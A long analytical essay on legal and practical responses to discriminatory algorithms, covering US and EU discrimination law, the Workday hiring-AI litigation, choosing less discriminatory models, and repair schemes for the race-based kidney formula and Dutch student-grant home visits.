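On 30 June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and the law firm Ogletree reports that the final rule appeared on 6 July. In *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary programmes that favoured under-represented groups. The rescission does not reverse those decisions, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions have undermined them. In *Ames* (2025), for instance, the Court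 held that employees from majority groups face no extra burden when they sue under Title VII, so a man who challenges a correction that favours women has the same protection as a woman would.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. Doing so would not change the statute, but Ogletree points out that it would remove a safe harbour for employers that have validated their tests.

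### Credit and state law

The CFPB's rule ending disparate-impact liability in credit took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB had already dropped the doctrine from its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that lenders have underserved. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, sex or national origin to decide who qualifies (Leung, 2026). Before the change, these programmes were one of the few ways an American lender could openly favour a disadvantaged group.

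The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, help companies test models for discrimination, so they also have a commercial interest. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and lenders have to follow the new rule for now. Consumer Finance Monitor, an industry blog, reports that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB, because the credit statute lacks the wording that courts usually rely on to allow disparate-impact claims.

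Mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, and many states have kept disparate impact liability, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Leung lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

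Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in employment still applies, and that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

### Lawsuits over automated hiring

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say may indicate race. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

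The judge accepted that Workday, although only a vendor, could be an "agent" of employers that had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to its software (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). In March 2026 she held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants (HR Dive), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal early on disparate-impact claims under that law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the July ruling and the main earlier ones.

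Her order of 22 June 2026 matters more for proxies. One plaintiff alleges that the software can screen people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives the example of gaps in employment history, like Leyla's. The judge let this claim continue without deciding whether it is true. She also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that under this law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. Applicants outside California may also be able to bring claims under it.

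On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation, which is a serious weakness if the filings describe the evidence fairly.

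Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But in 2024 employers using Workday's recruiting software made about 27 million offers from more than 356 million applications, or one for every 13, so most applicants would report rejection from both groups even if the features were biased. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

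In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in August 2025, an applicant alleges that screening software from another vendor, iCIMS, used colleges, employment history and postcodes in ways that excluded African American applicants. Swisher also cites *Huskey v. State Farm*, in which an Illinois judge allowed a disparate-impact claim over automated insurance processing to continue under the Fair Housing Act in 2023.

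### Justification and positive action in Europe

Under European law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the organisation has to justify its rule, including why a less harmful one would not work. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that no other feasible method keeps passengers safe.

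There is almost no such defence for direct discrimination, which can include using a proxy inseparable from a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues also describe a "subjective" form of direct discrimination, in which the characteristic influences a decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously. Courts have no clear test for applying this form to software. The concept fits better where officials make the final decision, as they did with DUO's home visits.

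In a mostly Roma neighbourhood in Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ put meters about six metres up, saying that people tampered with them. Elsewhere it put them less than two metres up. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise, CHEZ had to show that nothing less restrictive would have worked and that the harm was not disproportionate. The Court also held that the law protected the claimant, who ran a shop in the neighbourhood but was not Roma. On that reasoning, majority applicants in District X could also challenge the rule that excludes them.

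EU law permits limited positive action, meaning measures that help a disadvantaged group. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer could make exceptions for individual men. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule under which a less qualified woman could be chosen over a more qualified man. Software that added five points to every woman's score would almost certainly be unlawful under these rulings. A preference between equally qualified applicants might be lawful if someone considered each case individually.

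If a bank's model overstates women's risk, lowering its estimates for women would make them more accurate, but accuracy does not always justify using gender. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference. It is safer to find the input that causes the error, such as an employment gap, and change how the model treats that input for everyone.

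### Choosing among similar models

A less discriminatory alternative avoids much of this conflict because it can apply the same rule to everyone. Many models can fit the same records about equally well while making mistakes about different people. Suppose that a bank tests three models on 500 men and 500 women, and that 400 people in each group repaid their loans. Each model would approve 760 people. As before, the bank earns €1,125 on a repaid loan and loses €4,500 on a default.

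| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Impact ratio | Defaulters approved | Repayers refused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 (86%) | 330 (66%) | 0.77 | 66 | 106 | €483,750 |
| B | 400 (80%) | 360 (72%) | 0.90 | 67 | 107 | €478,125 |
| C | 380 (76%) | 380 (76%) | 1.00 | 82 | 122 | €393,750 |

Model B makes only two more mistakes than A, a difference that chance could easily explain, since the two models disagree about at least 60 people. B is a plausible less discriminatory alternative, whereas C would cut profit by almost a fifth. If these were hiring tests, B would probably satisfy the EEOC's existing guidelines, which ask for alternatives that are "substantially equally valid". Under the Office of Legal Counsel's stricter reading, the employer could object to even a small extra cost.

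Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that when a system has a disparate impact, a fairer model of similar accuracy almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. However, a highly accurate model cannot approve two groups at the same rate if they repay at different rates. If 400 of 500 men and 350 of 500 women would repay, any model that approves equal numbers of both must make at least 50 mistakes, by refusing men who would repay or approving women who would default. A model that makes only 20 mistakes must leave a gap of at least six percentage points between the approval rates. Less accurate models have more room for improvement in principle, but nobody may know how to find the better version.

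For simple models, a search can sometimes give a definite answer. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that either finds a fairer linear model with the required performance or proves that none exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) identifies mathematical and computational limits on searches in general, but gives evidence that these limits are weak.

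The gains may not last with new applicants. Suppose a bank trains 100 models that all have a true gap of ten points, and chance independently shifts each measured gap up or down by about two points. The smallest measured gap will be about five points, but if the bank picks that model, the gap among new applicants will be about ten. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this "d-hacking", whether or not the developer does it deliberately. The bank can guard against it by using one set of records to choose the model and a separate set to test it.

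Under Title VII, applicants have to prove that an alternative exists, but they rarely have the data to build one. In *Mobley*, the magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday did not control it. Maatman and colleagues report that the plaintiffs have had to ask the employers, some of which told them to ask Workday. Under the EEOC's guidelines, employers should look for alternatives when they validate a test, so rescinding the guidelines would leave even more of that search to applicants.

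Black, Koepke and colleagues would put a duty of reasonable search on the companies that develop and use the models. That makes sense for a vendor or a large bank, which has the records and trains many versions of its models anyway. A small employer that buys its software can do little more than ask the vendor what it tried. Companies can object that a search has no clear stopping point, and Laufer and colleagues accept that the law can't define a sufficient search by numbers alone.

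### Whether group-conscious correction is fair

Those who oppose all group-conscious correction argue that people should be judged as individuals. A firefighter who passed New Haven's exam lost his chance of promotion because of how other people of his race had scored. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" are too broad and arbitrary to justify giving or withholding a job. It also argues that preferences may never end and that they shift burdens to members of other groups. Model B puts such a burden on men, 30 fewer of whom get loans than under model A.

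Others reply that ignoring people's group membership does not stop earlier disadvantage from affecting them. Swisher argues that classifications can partly create the outcomes they predict. If a lender labels somebody high-risk and charges her more, the higher payments make her more likely to default, and her default then seems to confirm the label. A model trained on that record will learn from it even if the model ignores ethnicity.

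The objection to group-conscious decisions is persuasive against separate thresholds, which can give two people with the same score different decisions. It is much weaker against replacing a bad target. Obermeyer and colleagues used race to discover the problem with a health-care score, then changed its target from costs to illnesses. The new score favoured sicker patients of every race.

Choosing model B falls between these cases. A man refused by B but not by A can complain that the bank chose B partly because of gender. But he had no prior right to model A, which may have been just the first one the bank trained, and a woman refused only by A could complain just as reasonably if the bank knew about B and kept A. If the two models work equally well, reducing an unexplained disparity seems a better reason for choosing one than the order in which they were trained. That reasoning depends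 on measuring the disparity correctly and on the improvement lasting in use, and Amsterdam's improvement did not last.

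## Repairing past decisions, and the trade-off with preventing new ones

Suppose Leyla Demir's bank finds a lawful correction, and its new model stops overstating the risk of people who were off work through illness. The bank had already refused Leyla's application using the old model, so she borrowed the €9,000 from another lender at 14% interest instead of the 9% her own bank would have charged. Over four years, the refusal costs her about €1,050. The bank is unaware of her other loan, and she doesn't know that its model was at fault.

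### From a known fault to a list of people

To find her, the bank first has to work out when the fault affected decisions. It needs more than the dates when the old model went in and out of use, because it may have retrained the model or moved the threshold in between. If the threshold moved, the same inflated score can lead to a refusal in one year and a loan in another.

The bank then recovers each application as it stood on the day of the decision, along with the model version and threshold used. It cannot substitute current data, because Leyla has stayed in work since then and would score better today even under the faulty model.

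With those records, a computer can rescore the old applications. If Leyla's corrected score is 17%, she should have had her loan. Some people got a loan but paid too much interest because of an inflated score, and a search that covers only refusals will miss them. Under the new model, the bank might also have refused a few people it accepted, but it has no good reason to change loans it has already made. If prejudiced staff caused the harm, there is no formula to rerun, so somebody has to reread the files, preferably without seeing the original decision.

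The bank must also decide whom to count as harmed. A narrow rule includes only people whose result would have been different without the fault, and requires proof for each person. A broad rule includes everyone who went through the faulty process. The American transplant system chose a narrow rule for its kidney waiting list, while the Dutch government chose a broad one for student grants.

The remedy depends on what people lost. Leyla's bank could refinance her expensive loan at 9% and refund the extra interest she has already paid. Other organisations might cancel a fine, offer a new interview or move somebody up a queue.

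### A kidney formula that used race

The kidney formula used race directly instead of a proxy for it. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The estimate, called eGFR, is normally above 90 in younger adults and below 15 in the most severe stage of kidney disease. For decades the standard formulas also multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.21 in one version and 1.159 in another, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the adjustment dates from 1999 and was based on a false theory about creatinine and studies with few Black participants.

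In the United States, an adult who is not on dialysis can start collecting waiting time for a transplant once her eGFR falls to 20. People with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. Suppose a Black patient's result without the multiplier is 19:

19 × 1.159 = 22

She doesn't qualify, although a white patient with the same creatinine, age and sex does. She has to wait until her result without the multiplier falls to 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If it falls by 1.6 points a year, the multiplier delays her by 1.7 years.

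Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. They reached the threshold for transplant eligibility sooner when the formula for estimating kidney function left out race. Removing race eliminates a systematic difference between groups, but individual estimates can still be inaccurate because commonly used formulas did not match direct measurements of kidney function well.

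The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban applied only to future calculations, so Black patients already on the list kept the late starting dates that the old formulas had given them. A second rule, which took effect on 5 January 2023, gave hospitals a year to find these patients on their lists and have their dates moved earlier.

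*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) describes how two OPTN committees designed the repair. They first proposed a voluntary search because they expected hospitals to object to the work, but most of the comments they received were in favor of a compulsory one. A patient qualifies if she is registered as Black and has an old record on which her eGFR was above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. For example, a record of 22 with the multiplier and 19 without it counts, but a record of 14 and 11 does not, because the patient was already below the threshold by either formula.

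The credit can also cover time before the patient joined the list. Normally, a patient who is not on dialysis gets waiting time only from the day she registers. The repair therefore assumes that a correct result would have led a doctor to refer her at once. This assumption is generous, but the old formula did delay referrals. The committees included patients on dialysis, although some members wanted to exclude them, arguing that doctors refer patients of every race too late and that the formula was not always to blame.

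### What the credits achieved

Howell (2024) found in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* that 13,528 patients received credit in the first year. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a longer study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. According to HCPLive, they counted 21,119 credited patients by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. A quarter of the patients gained less than 0.9 years, a quarter gained more than 3.0, and the largest gain was 21 years.

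The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then declined at the same pace, which gives little reason to think the credits were losing their effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the credited patients received a kidney during the study. One patient, Craig Merritt, had his transplant a few days after learning that he would get four years of credit (American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*).

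The study compares periods before and after the policy, so some other change in early 2023 could have contributed, though it would have had to affect mainly Black candidates. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for differences such as diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis, and also found a rise only among Black candidates. Deaths on the waiting list did not appear to differ between the groups after the policy began.

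### Patients whom the search missed

Khazanchi was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports a similar figure from the transplant researcher Jesse Schold, who found credits for 32% of Black candidates' listings. (The counts that HCPLive gives for Khazanchi's study, 21,119 of 56,344, would make it 37%, so the figures probably cover slightly different populations.)

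These are shares of all Black candidates, many of whom may never have qualified. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so the old formula could not have delayed them. Nobody knows how many candidates qualified nationally. The OPTN committees had considered making each hospital submit a full list of the Black candidates it judged eligible and ineligible. Collecting new data would have required another public consultation and delayed the credits, so the committees settled for a signed statement that the hospital had finished its search, and all 230 kidney programmes signed one.

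The best evidence on who was missed comes from single hospitals. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) traced 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine, which runs the largest transplant centre in Illinois.

| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 | 40% |
| No qualifying laboratory record | 104 | 38% |
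| Already off the waiting list | 26 | 9% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9% |
| Died before the review | 9 | 3% |

The paper calls all 274 patients eligible, but they came from a list of the hospital's Black candidates, and nobody had yet checked their results. Of the 213 who were still waiting, 104 had no record that proved a delay. Depending on how many of those 104 the formula had delayed, the search missed between 0% and 49% of the people still on the list whom it should have helped.

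Old test results are scattered among family doctors, emergency departments, dialysis centres and commercial laboratories, and transplant hospitals often can't see them. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some clinics erased results from the old formula. Schold points out that patients who had seen doctors regularly probably had more tests on record. A repair that depends on old records can therefore work best for patients who already had better access to care.

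Hospitals also varied in how much effort they put in. Jefferson, a hospital in Philadelphia, had obtained 102 credits by 10 April 2023, an eighth of the national total at the time, and its staff came in at weekends to search old results (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Two other single-hospital studies found credits for 26% and 54% of the patients they examined. Differences between the patients could explain some of that range, but differences in how the hospitals searched probably explain some too.

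Hospitals still have to check every newly listed patient. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposed that each hospital write down which sources it searches and tell patients whether it found a qualifying record. These rules took effect on 10 September 2025 (OPTN, 2025). They should make searches more consistent, but they don't help people who died waiting or never got onto a list. Jazmin Evans, a kidney patient quoted by The Markup (2025), says some people "will probably never know this happened to them".

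### Repaying Dutch students

DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, owed people money because it had used a biased score and biased staff choices to select students for home visits, then fined many of them or demanded their grants back. On 29 October 2024, the Overijssel district court ruled in one student's case that this selection made the evidence from the visit unlawful. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision regardless of whether the student had lived at the address.

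Two weeks later the education minister, Eppo Bruins, told parliament that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand from this selection process between 2012 and June 2023. His letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), explains that he expected other courts to reach the same result and did not want to make students sue. Random checks from 2014 and 2017 had also shown that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. About 10,000 students will get an average of €4,700. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports a total of €61 million, including €14 million for administration.

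When Bruins wrote, about 80 court cases were pending and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. That is about one case or request for every hundred students DUO is now repaying. If the government had waited for complaints, it would have reached very few of these students.

The broad rule also avoids a problem that limited the kidney repair, because students don't have to produce old documents and DUO doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity. The drawback is that it also repays students who did give a false address. The Ministerie van OCW told parliament in March 2024 that inspectors had found misuse in roughly a third of home visits, but nobody can now establish how many of those findings were right. Bruins called repaying cheats socially undesirable but accepted it. That seems defensible, because an agency that could keep the money it collected through discriminatory checks would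 have less reason to stop them.

Returning the money doesn't compensate students for years of debt or distress. In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for this harm, and Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out what it will offer.

| Students | Number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Had a home visit but no fine or repayment demand | About 12,000 | €500 |
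| Had a home visit and a fine or repayment demand | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Had a home visit in the trials of 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | The same terms, if they come forward |

A student who chooses an individual assessment gives up the flat offer and has to prove her losses, so she could end up with less. The government expects to spend €80 million on these damages, about half of it on administration. It hopes to finish the repayments in 2028 and the damages in 2030, at least 18 years after some of the home visits. DUO will handle the claims itself, although students have questioned whether it can judge them objectively. In parliament, Boomsma agreed that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation but objected to the €2,000 payments as unjust (*Motie van het lid Boomsma*, 2026).

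The ministry says it drew on earlier Dutch repair schemes. The largest was for tens of thousands of parents whom the tax authority had wrongly treated as childcare-benefit fraudsters. Amnesty International concluded in 2021 that the authority's algorithms had led to ethnic profiling. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent €30,000, which was more than some had lost and far too little for others, who then waited years for an individual assessment. The government had first set aside about half a billion euros for the scheme, and the cost has since grown to several billion.

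### Queues, jobs and money

When a hospital credits one kidney patient, she moves ahead of others who also need a kidney. The physician L. Ebony Boulware, who did not take part in Khazanchi's study, wrote that its findings suggest that improving care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races". The figures support a weaker claim. The study included about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. If each additional transplant for a Black patient had come at the expense of someone from another group, the others' rate would have fallen by roughly:

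5.3 / 2.2 = 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings

The confidence interval for the others runs from −1.8 to 0.7, so a complete transfer is unlikely, though a fall of 1.8 would account for three-quarters of the gain. (HCPLive gives the estimate as 0.6, but the interval's midpoint is about −0.6, so a minus sign is probably missing.) The total number of transplants was growing, which can keep every group's rate from falling. But a kidney that goes to a credited patient can't go to the person who would otherwise have been next. That person may also be Black, perhaps one of the patients at Northwestern whose old results nobody could find.

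The credits are defensible even if other patients lose places. A patient who was ahead only because the formula had delayed someone else had a weak claim to stay there. This defence holds only if the credits are accurate, because an excessive credit puts a patient ahead of someone who qualified earlier.

Past decisions are easier to repair when they involved money. The two DUO schemes together cost about €141 million, or roughly €8 for each person in the Netherlands, and no student loses a grant because another is repaid too much. A job is more like a kidney, because giving it to one person means another goes without. An employer that wrongly rejected a woman three years ago can't give her the post without dismissing the man who has it, and he did nothing wrong. It could offer her the next suitable vacancy and pay the wages she lost in the meantime. The employer then bears most of the burden,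 though another applicant misses out on the vacancy.

### Individual review or a flat sum

The OPTN committees considered giving each approved patient the same amount of time but rejected it because the delays varied so much. If everyone had received 1.7 years, half of the credited patients would have got too little, and the one who lost 21 years would have got back less than a tenth of that time. A flat credit for every Black candidate would have helped people without records, but it would also have moved patients whom the formula never delayed ahead of people who had waited longer.

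For money, whether to review individually depends on how many of the decisions were wrong. Suppose a wrongful refusal cost each applicant €600 and a review costs €50. Paying everyone without a review is cheaper only if:

€600 × share of refusals that were right < €50

This holds only when fewer than about 8% of the refusals were right. A bank that had wrongly refused one applicant in ten should therefore review the files. DUO's case is different because no review could now establish where a student lived in 2014. DUO combines a flat offer, which gives most people a quick result, with an optional individual assessment for those with larger losses, which is useful only if they can still find the evidence.

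### Keeping records and looking for mistakes

Repairing past decisions requires the kind of old records that organisations must delete under privacy rules. DUO can't contact the students from its 2009–2012 trials because it can't identify them accurately, so it will put a notice on its website. Leyla's bank could keep old applications, model versions and thresholds in a separate archive that its lending and marketing staff can't open, and delete them after the deadline for legal claims. The bank would not need her ethnicity or medical file to rescore her application. Repairing the kidney decisions did require a record of race, because race had changed the result.

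An organisation that looks for past mistakes may also give people grounds for claims against it. Students can ask DUO to reopen a closed case only if there are new facts, and Bruins judged that the investigations and the government's apology qualified. In the United States, a Black veteran is suing the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that has long run the transplant network, over the kidney formula. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge let the case proceed in February 2026. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to look for mistakes. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by reducing penalties for organisations that find and repair their own mistakes and increasing them for those that ignored warnings. But a complete exemption would leave the people who were harmed without compensation.

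Staff also have to correct the training data, or DUO's next model could learn from the old findings of misuse even after every student has got their money back. They should mark each old decision as reversed and keep the original entry, because an auditor who saw only the corrected version could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

### One budget for repair and prevention

Suppose a bank has refused 20,000 loan applications over five years, and 2,000 of those refusals were wrong. Reviewing all 20,000 files at €50 each would cost €1 million. The bank could instead correct its model for €400,000, which would prevent 400 wrong refusals a year.

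| | Review past refusals | Correct the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €1,000,000 | €400,000 |
| Wrong refusals found or prevented | 2,000 | 400 a year |
| Cost for each, after one year | €500 | €1,000 |
| Cost for each, after two years | €500 | €500 |
| Cost for each, after five years | €500 | €200 |

Prevention looks better if the correction works for more than two years, which isn't guaranteed, since Amsterdam's correction failed in its first live test. The comparison also changes if the bank doesn't review every file by hand. Suppose it first rescores all the old applications and finds 5,000 whose result might change, including 1,800 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. Reviewing those 5,000 would cost €250,000, or €139 for each wrong refusal found. The bank could then pay for both the review and the correction with €650,000, though it would miss the other 200 people it wrongly refused.

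Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the wrong refusals but overturn 5% of the 18,000 correct ones, they will reverse 2,700 decisions. A third of those reversals, 900, will give loans to people the bank was right to refuse, and some of them will default.

The €1 million covers only finding the wronged applicants. If each lost €600, compensating all 2,000 would cost another €1.2 million. The bank would count this as a cost of repair, but if it doesn't pay, the applicants bear the loss themselves. Some also lost much more than the average. One carer couldn't replace her car and had to give up her job, and a refund of interest wouldn't cover that.

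Preventing wrong decisions also saves the cost of repairing them later. If the faulty model stays in use, the bank adds about 4,000 refusals a year, 400 of them wrong, and reviewing those by hand would cost €200,000. Avoiding that expense covers the cost of correcting the model in two years, but only a bank that expects to repair its mistakes can count this saving.

The sum's most serious omission is the difference between a person the bank has already wronged and one it might wrong next year. A shop that has overcharged its customers still owes them refunds after it fixes the till. Likewise, treating the next applicant fairly doesn't make up for what the bank did to Leyla. This is a strong reason to fund repair separately instead of making it compete with prevention.

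That argument has limits. If each refusal had cost the applicant €20, spending €500 to find each one would mostly benefit the reviewers, and a public notice with a simple claim form would make more sense. A public agency also has to take the money from other services. Next year's applicants have a claim too, because a bank that keeps using a model after finding it faulty wrongs them knowingly.

Stopping the harm is therefore more urgent, but it need not use up the money for repair. Until the new model is ready, a loan officer could check every refusal that involves a long gap in employment. If a quarter of the year's 4,000 refusals involve such a gap, the checks would cost €50,000.
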